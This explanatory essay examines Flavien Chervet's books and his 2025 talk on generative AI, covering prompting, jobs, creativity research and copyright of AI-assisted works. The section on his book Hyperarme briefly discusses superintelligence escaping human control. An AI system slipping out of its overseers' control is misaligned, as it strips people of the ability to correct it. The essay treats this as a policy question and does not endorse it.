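# Flavien Chervet's views on how generative AI will transform work and society

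## Flavien Chervet's books and talks

Flavien Chervet, born in 1993, is a French author, entrepreneur and public speaker on artificial intelligence. Much of his work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. He has published four books since 2023. The two most recent are about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A talk he gave in October 2025 dealt mostly with what people can already do with AI. The tourism agency of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the region around Lyon, hosts the slides.

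Chervet closes his talk *Intelligences numériques* ("Digital intelligences") with a list of his own roles. He is the founder of Studio Entremondes, which the slides name but don't describe, and co-founder and innovation director of a school called IRIIG. He leads two AI communities that organise meetups, one in Paris and one in Lyon, and calls himself a poet and digital artist. All of these descriptions are his own. He gains commercially when organisations decide that AI matters, because he sells a book on how to use it and helps direct an innovation school. His claims may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

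The International Research Institute for Innovation and Growth (IRIIG) is a private school in Lyon that teaches innovation management to students in their fourth and fifth years of higher education. The company behind it has been active since March 2019, according to Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the official French business register. *Cas d'écoles* (Debrandt, Denjean and Hooge, 2020), a study for the Lyon metropolitan authority, reports that Stephan Galy founded the school because he thought people lacked the resilience to get through a century of upheaval in their professional lives. The school therefore aims to teach students "to learn and to unlearn", on the view that any fixed set of skills will eventually become obsolete. Students carry out consulting assignments for start-ups, and the school selects them for qualities such as creativity and critical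 thinking, with no required subjects. In 2020 a year there cost €11,000.

IRIIG promotes itself as the first school to teach only innovation management, and its manifesto calls innovation "the key to a better world". Local press coverage has been favorable, and Bouchon (2026), in *IRIIG Lyon*, called the school a winning bet after seven years. Chervet's role in the school is less clear. Debrandt and colleagues name Galy as the founder and do not mention Chervet. A one-page profile might name only one of several founders, so the two accounts need not conflict, but it would be rash to attribute the school's teaching philosophy to Chervet.

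### Four books, from creativity to superintelligence

Chervet describes the first book, *Hypercreation* (2023), as an essay on AI and creativity. The thesis isn't clear from this description, since such an essay could treat AI as a tool that expands what people can make or as a rival to people who make things for a living. These two views would lead to very different forecasts for creative work.

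*Hyperprompt* (2024) is a manual on prompting, the practice of writing instructions, or prompts, for a generative AI. The word "prompt" comes from computing, where it referred to the command line, according to Université de Bordeaux's guide *L'art du prompt*. The guide also explains that the wording of a prompt shapes the chatbot's answer, which is why someone might want a manual. Chervet himself bills the book as the French reference work on the subject. Writing a manual implies that the skill matters enough, and will last long enough, to justify a book. This fits a little awkwardly with IRIIG's founding idea that particular skills expire and only the ability to learn new ones keeps its value. One way to reconcile the two is to learn prompting now and expect to unlearn it, but whether Chervet would agree is an open question.

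The argument of Chervet's third book, *Hyperarme* (2025), is much better documented. Its full title translates roughly as "Hyperweapon: anatomy of a planetary disquiet". It is a 322-page essay with a glossary, published by Nullius in verba in Grenoble, in a series that Chervet himself coordinates. An unsigned summary in the catalogue of the French defence ministry's digital libraries starts from the premise that artificial superintelligences are on their way. Humanity could follow "the path of the Manhattan Project", the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, which would turn AI into the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history. Or it could follow "the path of CERN", the particle physics laboratory near Geneva jointly funded by European states, which would make AI the occasion for the greatest international cooperation in history. According to the summary,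 humanity's control over what it has created is at stake in this choice.

The premise has no date or probability attached, yet the choice is urgent only if superintelligence is fairly near. In *Superintelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence department, Vallotton (2025) defines it as an intelligence that surpasses human cognitive abilities in all domains, which is stricter than the usual "nearly all". The report describes a gradual progression from today's narrow systems to a general AI and then to superintelligence. If the progression is gradual, governments may face a long series of smaller decisions, some of them reversible, and the image of a single fork in the road becomes less apt.

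The summary also joins two different dangers, that somebody will use a weapon of mass destruction they control and that a superintelligence will escape human control. States that pooled their research might avoid the first and still face the second, since a joint laboratory can build a machine it does not understand about as easily as a national one can. The summary does not explain how cooperation would help keep a superintelligence under control, though a book of this length may well do so. Cooperation might remove the pressure to hurry, or let countries inspect one another's work. It is also unclear where private companies fit, since both historical models were public programmes and companies build most of the leading AI systems.

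The fourth book, *HELO* (2025), is a comic that Chervet describes as a work of foresight about the arrival of superintelligences. In the talk, he invited the audience to "join the adventure" on the book's website. His one-line description doesn't include the plot or indicate whether the arrival goes well.

In order, the four books move from the use of AI towards what it may become. But only *Hyperarme* is demonstrably about danger. *HELO* could be hopeful, and *Hypercreation* may have dwelt on risks as early as 2023. The vocabulary of the first book also persists in the third, *Hyperarme*, which is part of a series called *Les Artifices de la Création* and whose summary ends on the control of "our creation". More importantly, Chervet continued to cover practical uses after he took on geopolitics. He devoted most of the slides in his October 2025 talk, given the same year the two later books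 came out, to demonstrations of use.

### The October 2025 talk

The deck's twenty slides include the headings, the order of topics and the full wording of the prompts Chervet prepared, but not his speech or the AI's replies. They therefore don't show how well the AI did the tasks, how many attempts it took or what Chervet told the audience about its mistakes. Even a complete record of a stage demonstration would be weak evidence about work in general, because the speaker picks the task and nobody does the same task without AI for comparison.

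The subtitle places the audience "au cœur d'une révolution civilisationnelle" (at the heart of a civilisational revolution). The opening is followed by a heading on "the revolution of foundation models" and then three demonstrations. In the first, under a heading that calls prompting a key new skill for all occupations, Chervet showed a one-line request for a job advert next to a long, detailed one. In the second, on image editing "within everyone's reach", he asked for a hotel complex at the end of a path, blended into the landscape, an example suited to an audience from tourism. The third was billed as producing a unique jewellery concept in five minutes, and continued with music and a web page for the jewel.

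Three short headings follow, with no text beneath them. "La musique s'accélère" (the music is speeding up) presumably introduced the pace of change. "D'une réponse à un résultat" (from an answer to a result) fits the idea of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of returning a single answer. This reading is an inference, since the word "agent" does not appear in the deck. The third heading is "the place of authenticity". The talk then closes with the comic, the other books and the biography. No heading concerns job losses, regulation or the control of AI, and geopolitics and superintelligence come up only in the descriptions of the books. Chervet may have talked about any of these.

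The talk begins with foundation models, and much of the rest depends on them. Chervet's slide has only the heading, so the explanation that follows is the general one, not his. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks.

Before foundation models, a company usually needed a separate system for each task it wanted to automate. Sorting customer complaints and translating contracts, for example, each required its own labelled examples and development project. The developer of a foundation model pays for the expensive training once and spreads the cost over all the users, who adapt the model with a prompt or a modest amount of extra training.

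Some invented figures show why this could affect many occupations at once. Suppose that a dedicated system costs €100,000 to build, and that automating a certain task would save €20,000 over the life of the system, so nobody builds it. If a ready-made model can do the task after €1,000 of setup and checking, the task becomes worth automating. In general, when the cost of automating a task falls from C to c, every task whose value lies between c and C becomes worth automating in the same period, whether it belongs to a lawyer, a hotel manager or a nurse filling in forms. Later improvements to the model also benefit all of these tasks at once, and its faults appear in every occupation that relies on it.

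Automating a whole occupation is harder than automating one task, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A model may handle the drafting in a job while people still do the negotiating or the lifting, or bear the legal responsibility. Checking the model's work also costs money. In the example above, if a mistake is expensive and only a specialist can spot it, the €1,000 may become €30,000, and automation would no longer be worthwhile. Foundation models plausibly expose many occupations to automation at the same time, but how fast each one changes depends on its mix of tasks and on how much its employers trust the results.

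This affects what the subtitle's "civilisational revolution" can mean. The deck uses "revolution" twice, once for civilisation and once for foundation models, and Chervet probably means that the revolution in foundation models is driving the one in civilisation. He could still be making at least two claims, one much larger than the other. The smaller claim is that generative AI, like printing or electricity, will spread through most kinds of work and change how people organise it over some decades. The larger claim, made in the summary of *Hyperarme*, is that humanity is about to share the world with something more capable than itself and may lose control of it. The demonstrations can at least illustrate the smaller claim, but a job advert or a piece of jewellery, however good, could not support the larger one.

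The two claims also need different evidence. Figures on AI use at work, productivity and hiring would count for or against the smaller claim. The larger claim depends on how quickly AI abilities are growing and whether developers can keep very capable systems under control. Someone could accept the smaller claim and reject the larger one, and an audience of tourism professionals could have been persuaded of either. In the slides, Chervet does not commit to one of them or give a timescale against which the subtitle could later be judged wrong.

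## Prompting as a skill for every job, and what AI agents change

Chervet's most definite claim about work in the October 2025 talk is the heading of the first demonstration, "Prompter : une nouvelle compétence clé pour tous les métiers" (prompting: a new key skill for every occupation). He illustrates it with two prompts that make the same request. The short one asks the AI, in one sentence, to propose a job description that will help find an innovation project manager. The long one is well over a hundred words and comes from an imagined employer, the human resources director of Vulcania, a theme park about volcanoes near Clermont-Ferrand.

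### The two versions of the job advert

The short prompt gives the model little more than a job title. Thousands of employers could send the same prompt, so the model will probably write an advert that would more or less suit any of them. Chervet asks for a *fiche de poste*, which in French personnel departments usually means an internal description of duties, whereas an advert is an *offre d'emploi*, but a model could reasonably produce either.

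The long prompt starts by giving the AI the role of an expert in human resources and employer branding. This role adds no facts about Vulcania, but it may steer the answer towards the vocabulary and layout of professional adverts. The rest of the paragraph sets the style by saying that the expert writes clear and original job descriptions, with the right dose of humour and phrases that make people want to join the company. These details make it clear that the document is a job advert, since an internal list of duties wouldn't need humour.

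The employer's situation comes next. The job is in Clermont-Ferrand, and the new hire will create activities for the park and speed up the staff's move to digital tools. Candidates must be creative, experienced, and familiar with generative AI and prompt engineering, so Chervet's imaginary employer already treats prompting as a hiring criterion. The model could not have inferred any of this from the short prompt.

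After repeating the request, Chervet adds a "method" that tells the AI to first take information and phrasing from Vulcania's web page on its social and environmental policy, then use a surprising metaphor, include humour and make the document very complete. Referring to the web page takes only one line and gives the model several paragraphs in the employer's own words. If the AI can't open the page, though, this doesn't work, and the AI may make up a plausible policy instead.

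The instruction to be "very complete" is riskier because the prompt gives no salary, contract type, start date or way to apply, all of which most applicants would want to know. A model that follows the instruction has to invent these details, leave blanks or ask. A human resources director would notice these omissions quickly, perhaps sooner than a specialist in prompts would.

That is also the best reason to teach prompting to everyone. The people who do the work know the missing facts. No AI developer or IT department knows what Vulcania wants from its project manager, but the director can write it down in ordinary French in a few minutes. A plumber who wants help with a quote or a teacher who wants an exercise at the right level can do the same, and all three can use the same chatbot. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, recommended that prompt specialists work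 with subject experts, who know what a good result looks like and why. For an everyday office task, one person can fill both roles after a short course.

Hiring offers some support for this view. Xpert.Digital, a trade website, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that specialist prompt writing, the hottest AI job of 2023, had almost vanished by 2025. Employers now want prompting more as a general skill. The account is second-hand, but it roughly fits Chervet's view, since employers have less need for prompt specialists if everybody can write prompts.

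Chervet's prompting recipe is standard. Cnam's *Comment rédiger un prompt efficace ?* (2025), a guide for trainers from a French public institution for adult education, recommends giving a context, a role, a task and constraints. Hub France IA's *Comment optimiser son prompt conversationnel ?* (2025) lists role, context, format, aim, tone and examples. These guides may well be copied from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that each ingredient works. Université de Bordeaux also calls prompting an essential skill, but only for people who want to get the most out of generative AI, which is a more modest claim than saying every occupation needs it. Chervet had a financial interest in the broader claim because he had a prompting manual, *Hyperprompt*, to sell.

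### What the role contributes

A comparison of the two prompts can't show which addition made the difference. The long prompt adds a role, the employer's situation, a web page and instructions on style to the basic request. Testing every combination of these four additions would take 16 versions of the prompt, each run several times because a model's answers vary between runs. Chervet's slides include only two of these versions, with none of the additions and with all four.

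Researchers have studied the use of roles on its own, calling it persona prompting. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions from six domains, using 38 expert roles. Language models judged the answers without being told which prompt produced each one. The differences were small overall, but the judges consistently found that expert roles made answers more expert, better structured and more professional in tone, though also harder to read and less direct. A better method of matching roles to questions improved the selection but did not remove this trade-off.

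Vulcania might like the professional tone in a job advert, but an advert that is harder to read could lose applicants. Chervet's role paragraph asks for clarity and catchy phrases, which may offset the effect, but the experiment did not test that combination. It also measured how expert an answer seemed to another language model, which doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether a human reader would prefer it. The paper warns against treating the scores as a definitive measure of human preference, and it covers only a limited set of models.

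*Principled Personas* (2025) sets three conditions for what a role should do, then measures what it does. In the Vulcania example, a model given the role of human resources expert should do the task at least as well as one given no role. Irrelevant details about the expert, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. Relevant details, such as the expert's level of training, should change the quality of the work in the expected direction.

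Across several tasks and models, expert roles often helped or did no harm, but occasionally they made performance worse. Adding details such as names and colours to the role frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Countermeasures made the most capable models more robust but often failed with smaller ones. Giving the role a biography, as some prompting advice encourages, may therefore reduce accuracy.

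*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which role-playing prompts weakened reasoning on some datasets, and one in which assigning a nationality biased the model's preferences towards that country. Results sometimes conflict within a single study, apparently because they depend heavily on how the prompt is built. *The Prompt Report* (2024) described models as extremely sensitive to details that had no obvious reason to matter, though newer models may be less sensitive.

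Giving the chatbot a role can still be useful, since it takes only one sentence and is sometimes a compact way to give information. For example, Cnam suggests that a trainer preparing a two-day management course ask the chatbot to play the head of a very small firm, which brings in a point of view that "expert in management" would not. But the evidence gives little reason to spend much of a training course on teaching people to write "You are an expert".

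### Missing facts and special wording

The experiments on roles don't bear on the rest of Chervet's long prompt, which is probably the more useful part. The argument for this rests more on logic than on measurement. If a good advert depends on three facts about the employer, each with five equally plausible values, a model without that information has a 1 in 125 chance of guessing all three. Neither a more expert tone nor a more intelligent model changes those odds, but the director can supply the facts in three short sentences.

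Special wording, by contrast, helps only to the extent that the model misunderstands plain language, so its advantage should shrink as models improve. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people waste time on trivial changes of wording, and proposes training them to state their requirements instead. It adds that even experts need many attempts to get the requirements right for a complicated task. Getting them right matters more when people reuse a prompt. If the Vulcania director saves the long prompt as a template, every later advert will start out without a salary.

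People can already have an AI write much of a prompt's wording. Hub France IA's *Comment faire générer son prompt ?* (2025) is a template for asking one AI to write the best prompt for another. It opens by giving the AI the role of an expert in prompt engineering. The user replaces the passages in square brackets with particulars, says which AI system and version the prompt is for, and specifies the tone or visual style. Chervet does something similar in the jewellery demonstration, where the chatbot writes the descriptions for the image and the music. In both cases, the person mostly supplies the particulars.

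Developers may also need to write less in their prompts. Guézennec (2026) reports in *Gueznet IA n°7*, a freelance web consultant's newsletter, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed 80% of its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The report is second-hand and doesn't establish why. Anthropic may have found the old instructions unnecessary, or it may have moved the same guidance into training.

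*Context Engineering* (2026) makes a blunter criticism. It is sympathetic to prompting but objects to the romantic mythology around it, such as lists of magic prompts and talk of an art of speaking to AI. That mythology sells courses and makes people feel they have mastered something, so they are reluctant to move on. Whether this applies to Chervet depends on what he teaches. *Hyperprompt* will stay useful if it mainly teaches people to work out what they want and what the model lacks, but not if it is a collection of formulas. The long Vulcania prompt has elements of both.

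### From an answer to a result

The heading "La musique s'accélère" ("The music speeds up") comes right after a demonstration that includes music, so it may be partly a pun, and it gives no rate of change. If Xpert.Digital is right about specialist prompt writers, their occupation went from fashionable to nearly extinct in about two years, which is fast for any labour market. That speed is also awkward for a talk that presents prompting as a key skill, because the same acceleration could make the skill obsolete.

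The next heading, "D'une réponse à un résultat" (from an answer to a result), suggests how. For the Vulcania director, the answer is the text of an advert, while the result is a good project manager who starts work in Clermont-Ferrand. An AI agent might help achieve this result by reading the company's files, drafting and posting the advert, sorting the applications and proposing a shortlist. *Context Engineering* makes a similar distinction. It finds that prompting works well with one question, one answer and one context, when the quality of the prompt directly determines the quality of the output. It also considers it a mistake to declare prompting dead, but its own subject is the move from single prompts to systems of several agents, where people have to design what information each agent receives.

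An agent can also find some of the missing facts itself. With access to the personnel files, it could look up the salary scale and the usual contract, so the director would no longer have to type them. But it can't look up decisions that nobody has made, such as whether Vulcania would accept a less experienced candidate who is unusually creative. If the director gives no instruction on this, the agent will in effect choose for them, possibly without anyone noticing.

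The agent also needs limits that a chatbot doesn't. The director can delete a chatbot's draft if the humour falls flat, but an agent may publish the advert or email a rejection to an applicant before the director can catch a mistake. The director should therefore specify which steps need approval, how much the agent may spend and which grounds for rejecting applicants are unlawful. This is still prompting, but it is much more like delegating a task as a manager than searching for a clever phrase.

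AI agents change checking even more. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) advises people to begin with their intention, specify the audience and treat any output as a draft. Checking a draft advert takes two minutes, but checking a shortlist is much harder because the serious mistakes are among the people left off it.

An agent might screen 200 applications for a vacancy, select ten and reject 190, including ten that should have gone through. If the director reads 20 of the rejected applications at random, there is still about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of those ten. Reading 40 lowers that chance to about 9%, but uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The director must also be able to recognise a wrongly rejected candidate, which requires hiring experience but no knowledge of AI.

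This suggests revising Chervet's claim. Most people who use AI at work will probably benefit from learning to say what they want, supply what the model can't know and check the results. Saying what they want and checking the results depend largely on knowledge of the occupation, and the part of the skill that is specific to AI will probably shrink. A short course for everyone could therefore be worthwhile, but one that covered only the wording of prompts would miss the part that agents make more important. Chervet may have drawn this conclusion himself on stage, since he placed the slide on results after the ones on prompts.

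### Jobs and dates

The slides contain no forecasts about jobs, no dates and no advice on schools or company strategy. But calling prompting a skill for every occupation assumes that workers will keep their jobs and do them with AI, since a course on prompting is much less useful to someone whose job disappears.

French economists disagree about how many people are in that position. BETA's *Job market* (2025) summarises an interview with Eve-Angeline Lambert of the University of Lorraine, who expects real productivity gains and new jobs, but also expects low-skilled routine jobs to disappear and the people who hold them to find it hard to retrain. Chevillon (2024), in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'emploi ?*, accepts that AI may replace people in certain tasks but thinks this concerns only a very small minority of posts. Both could be right if the routine jobs Lambert has in mind are few, but their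 views would lead to different policies on retraining.

Past forecasts cover an even wider range. Café IA (2025), in teaching material on AI and work, says the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that 47% of American jobs would be destroyed over 20 years. This overstates their finding, which was that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation. Café IA also cites a 2014 estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that 42% of French jobs were threatened. Three years later, France's Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an advisory council on employment, used another method and arrived at 10%. Because the results vary so much by method, it seems unwise to base a training policy on any one of them.

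According to a more recent estimate by Institut de l'Entreprise (2025), people could entrust 27% of tasks to AI by 2030, with technology and finance ahead of health and retail, and France adopting AI more slowly than northern Europe or the United States. The share of jobs lost could differ from 27%, because it also depends on how much demand grows. If AI took over 27% of the hours in every job and needed no supervision, the same output would require 73% of the labour, and employment would hold steady only if output rose by about 37%. Supervision and slow French adoption would both reduce the labour saved. The likelihood of demand growing that much varies greatly between fields such as software and insurance claims processing.

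## Creative work by non-specialists and the place of authenticity

Chervet's October 2025 talk includes a jewellery demonstration under the heading of a "unique" concept in five minutes. Someone with no training in the trade starts with an empty chat window and ends with a web page that has a picture of a jewel, an accompanying opera and a form for visitors' email addresses. The slides contain no theory of creativity, so this sequence of prompts is the best guide to what he thinks AI can do for people who have ideas but no craft.

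### From four artists to a web page

Chervet begins by telling the AI that it is a great jeweller. He then asks it to name four artists from far outside jewellery, "never seen" in that world, whose styles are colourful, graphic and abstract, and to invent a jewel inspired by each. The user chooses the trade, the style and how far from the trade to look, while the AI picks the artists and designs the jewels. The AI may wrongly pick an artist who already has a place in jewellery. Alexander Calder's colourful abstract mobiles fit the description well, for example, but he also made a great deal of jewellery, and a user who didn't know that would think the suggestion was new.

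The person then chooses one of the four concepts, and the AI condenses it into a single phrase of English visual keywords that includes the artist's name. The AI also adds a fixed ending specifying a black background, hyperrealism, fine detail and volumetric light. The phrase is evidently meant for an image generator, and the ending would make almost any object look like a luxury advert. Chervet's sample phrase, for earrings inspired by the aurora, omits the artist's name and the black background, so a model could follow either the rule or the example.

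For the music, the person asks for an elegant, poetic opera with piano. The AI writes a one-sentence description in English, choosing a style to match the jewel and a theme for the lyrics. For the web page, the person takes back control and specifies a dark grey background, 10% margins, an image at 70% of its size on the left with an audio player below it, and a thin, elegant typeface. The AI writes the code and the poetic text about the jewel. The code is in HTML and CSS, which set a page's content and appearance but can't store email addresses without a server or an outside service, so a beginner could publish a form that doesn't save the addresses customers enter.

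The instructions are therefore most exact about the web page and vaguest about the jewel. The result is also rightly called a "concept", because a picture doesn't show how much an earring weighs or whether the setting would hold the stones. A goldsmith would still have to work that out.

Chervet's image-editing demonstration, under the heading "within everyone's reach", uses a one-sentence prompt asking for a hotel complex "perfectly integrated" into the landscape. Doing this by hand takes practice in matching perspective, light and shadow, so the heading is fair as a claim about the technique, though not about judging the picture. Neighbours and the planning office want to know whether the hotel would blend into the valley, but the prompt tells the AI to assume that it does, so the picture would flatter a bad project as well as a good one.

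### The case for cheap attempts

The best argument for working this way is that AI makes ideas easier to try. Without it, someone with an idea for a piece of jewellery, a soundtrack and a shop page would have to pay several professionals or spend years learning their trades, so most of these ideas are never even sketched. In *Intelligence artificielle générative et création*, a report from a French training programme for cultural leaders, Bazenet, Colinmaire and colleagues find that generative AI lowers the technical and economic barriers to creation. They add that the artist's role shifts towards selecting and directing.

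Suppose that one idea in twenty is worth pursuing. Someone who can try four ideas has about a 19% chance of finding at least one, and someone who can try forty has about an 87% chance. This holds even if AI never improves any single idea. AI could help professionals too, since a client who brings a jeweller a picture gives a much clearer brief than one who relies on gestures.

A model asked only for a beautiful ring will tend to produce something that looks like a typical ring. Chervet's request for distant artists makes it start from a painter or a sculptor, which forces a combination it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. The user needs no knowledge of art history to make this request.

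The calculation assumes, though, that the person will recognise the good idea and that the forty ideas are really different from one another. If they are variations on three or four themes, most of the advantage disappears.

### Better work that looks more alike

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested the second assumption in a story-writing experiment published in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some without help, some with one plot idea from GPT-4, and some with up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had help rated the stories by those with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than the unassisted ones. Usefulness included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

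Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone did about as well as people alone. People working with AI outperformed those working without it by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average person to roughly the 61st percentile. The diversity of their ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations. The two figures measure different things and can't be subtracted, but the loss of variety is clearly substantial.

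*Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), by Wan and Kalman, is more encouraging for Chervet's method. They modified the Doshi and Hauser experiment by drawing the plot ideas from ten AI personas with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and favourite genres. On a scale where 1 means identical, plots from the same persona had an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.20 for plots from different personas. People who used this mixed pool wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI. Much of the sameness therefore seems to come from everyone using the same source in the same way, which users can change.

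Chervet's prompt asks the AI to draw on something far from jewellery, but lets the AI choose what. If two hundred people in the audience used the same prompt, many would probably get designs based on the same famous abstract painters. A hotelier in the Auvergne who asked for a brooch based on the lace of Le Puy-en-Velay, or on a grandmother's wallpaper, would be more likely to get something that nobody else has. The word "unique" in the heading implies a comparison with other people's jewels, which a single demonstration can't test.

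Platforms, as well as models, encourage uniformity. Partfaliaz's *The.Sycomore* (2026), an interview with a French art director who has used generative AI since 2022, observes that most AI artists settle into one signature style because platforms' algorithms reward consistency. The art director deliberately cultivated a range of styles, and focuses more on directing and curating than on prompting. But the art director has over fifteen years of experience in branding and advertising, so the example is little evidence of how well a beginner would curate.

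### Whether audiences care who made it

A slide near the end of Chervet's talk is headed "the place of authenticity". He may have meant honesty about the use of AI, the value of handmade things or the expression of a real person's experience. Since his audience was from tourism, he could also have meant the authenticity of places. Without his commentary, none of these views can safely be attributed to him. Researchers can, however, test whether people value a work less once they know that AI made it.

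People generally mark down art labelled as AI-made. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments with 2,965 participants and found that people did this even when they said they couldn't tell the work from human art, and even when they believed a person had collaborated on it. The last result suggests that saying "I directed the AI" won't fully remove the penalty for the jewel. Raj, Berg and Seamans later found a similar effect in creative writing. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, disclosing AI use lowered ratings by around 6% on average. This penalty is persistent but small, and a good enough work could easily outweigh it.

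Without a label, most people struggle to tell whether a work was made by AI. Two French legal scholars, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026), in *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l’intelligence artificielle*, cite an Ipsos study in which 97% of listeners failed to distinguish fully AI-generated music from music made by people. They also report that such tracks made up 44% of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer by April 2026. According to *Quand les machines créent*, fictitious AI-made bands such as The Velvet Sundown had hundreds of thousands of plays and verified artist status on Spotify. These plays don't prove that listeners would have avoided the music had they known it was AI-made, and some may have listened out of curiosity. Still, if disclosing AI use has even a small downside for sellers and hiding it is easy, they have a reason to keep quiet, and buyers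 may start to doubt everyone, including the goldsmith who made the piece by hand.

### What artists object to

Some of the objections are about what art is. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, co-founder of the art collective Obvious, says in Sorbonne Université's *When art meets artificial intelligence* that art depends on a person's desire to express a message, not on technique, and that algorithms have no such intent for the moment. Obvious itself makes art with AI, so his view leaves room for the tools but requires the user to have something to say. The jewellery prompts show little such intent, since the AI supplies even the theme of the opera.

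Philosophers have looked for a middle position. La Vie des idées (2026) reviews a book by J. Gabaret, who argues that AI has more in common with human artists and their culture than sceptics suppose. Gabaret accepts that a gap remains and describes AI works as having "mediated intentions" instead of full intentionality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Creative Discovery*, Labourdette is more enthusiastic and compares AI music with the synthesizer, which great musicians now use "without anyone crying scandal". Labourdette finds machine creativity interesting because it is inhuman.

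The comparison with the synthesizer is a good reply to the complaint that AI music is artificial, but it doesn't address the more serious economic complaint. Sénat's *L’intelligence artificielle et la création* (2025), the summary of a French parliamentary inquiry, describes something close to an existential threat, because developers train AI on cultural works without permission and the resulting systems then compete with those works' creators. Another document from the French Sénat argues that creators can legitimately claim a share of the wealth, since the models could not exist without them. A non-specialist who makes a jewel in five minutes benefits from this unpaid work, however innocently. Licensing could answer the objection without taking the tools away from anyone, but somebody would have to pay for it, and attempts that are now cheap might become slightly more expensive.

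In *L’avènement de l’IA dans les industries culturelles et créatives*, Tronçon (2026) objects to the story of an inevitable industrial revolution, arguing from several years of case studies, interviews and workshops that it leads people to adopt AI uncritically and helps justify the capture of value from human work. Tronçon lists deskilling, fragmented work and uniform content among the harms, but sees AI as exposing imbalances in the cultural and creative industries more than creating them. Tronçon proposes that workers help decide how, and whether, to use the tools, and cites sector reports in which 65% of professionals already use them.

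Deskilling is the hardest of these for Chervet's approach to deal with. If people increasingly contribute by choosing, they need good judgement, which until now they have mostly acquired by making things badly for years. Bazenet and colleagues likewise insist that using AI well still takes skill and critical judgement. Beginners may learn to choose by choosing, and forty quick attempts may teach them some of what one slow attempt would, but none of the experiments above lasted long enough to test this.

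### Copyright in works made partly with AI

Someone who sells the jewel will also want to know who owns the picture. The Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA) advises France's culture minister on copyright, and Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier presented their report to it on 9 July 2026. The report represents only their views and is not law. It concludes that existing copyright law can handle works made partly with AI and needs no new definition of originality. Under the report's approach, a "synthetic production", generated without significant human involvement, belongs in the public domain. A "hybrid production", in which a person plays an active part, gets full protection if it reflects that person's free and creative choices, with no provision for partial protection.

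A person can make those choices before generation, in the plan and the prompt; during it, by steering successive versions; or afterwards, by selecting, retouching and assembling. Choices at one of these stages are enough, provided they are visible in the finished object. In doubtful cases, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier ask whether the user is interchangeable. If anyone typing similarly generic instructions would have got an equally impersonal result, there is no author to protect.

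In February 2026 a Munich court refused copyright protection for a logo made from a 1,700-character prompt, holding that effort doesn't count. It compared the prompt to a written specification for a human developer, because the AI had made the design decisions. Picking one output from several was not enough either. An experiment by the legal scholar Cámara Águila helps to explain why. She sent the same detailed prompt to Google's Gemini a few minutes apart and got four images that differed greatly in pose, setting, colour and style, so a user who simply tries again gets a new result by chance. Courts elsewhere have been more generous. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI image whose user had adjusted the settings and gone through many versions.

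By these standards, the picture of the jewel would probably belong to nobody, and a competitor could copy it freely. Chervet's opening prompt is less than half as long as the one in Munich, anyone could send it, and the user's main later decision is to keep one concept out of four. The web page has a better chance of protection as an arrangement of image, music and text, since the US Copyright Office protected the arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual AI images. However, the page's grey backgrounds and rounded boxes are not very personal choices, which weakens its claim.

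French law can treat people as authors when they direct a work without executing it. In October 2025 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, approved a ruling that recognised an interviewer as the author of filmed interviews because she had planned their progression and chosen the questions, while the woman who only answered them was not a co-author. A user who brought an artistic project to the AI, rejected most of what it offered and reworked the rest could make a similar argument. Retouching the output helps such a claim most. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an AI image that its author had altered in many places, and someone who edited the hotel picture that thoroughly would have a stronger claim than someone who typed one sentence.

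The instruction to include the artist's name creates a different risk. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier consider a technique or a movement, such as geometric abstraction, free for anyone to use. But they would protect an artist's expressive identity where it takes the form of identifiable elements, so an image "in the manner of" a living painter could infringe if it reproduced those elements. A beginner who has just heard of the artist from a chatbot is unlikely to notice that the image reproduces them.

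If a dispute reaches court, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would first require the challenger to produce concrete signs that AI made the work without decisive human input. The person claiming copyright would then have to show which expressive choices were theirs. In April 2026, a claimant lost in the Düsseldorf appeal court after failing even to outline such choices. Drafts, intermediate versions and a log of prompts can serve as evidence, though the finished object counts for more.
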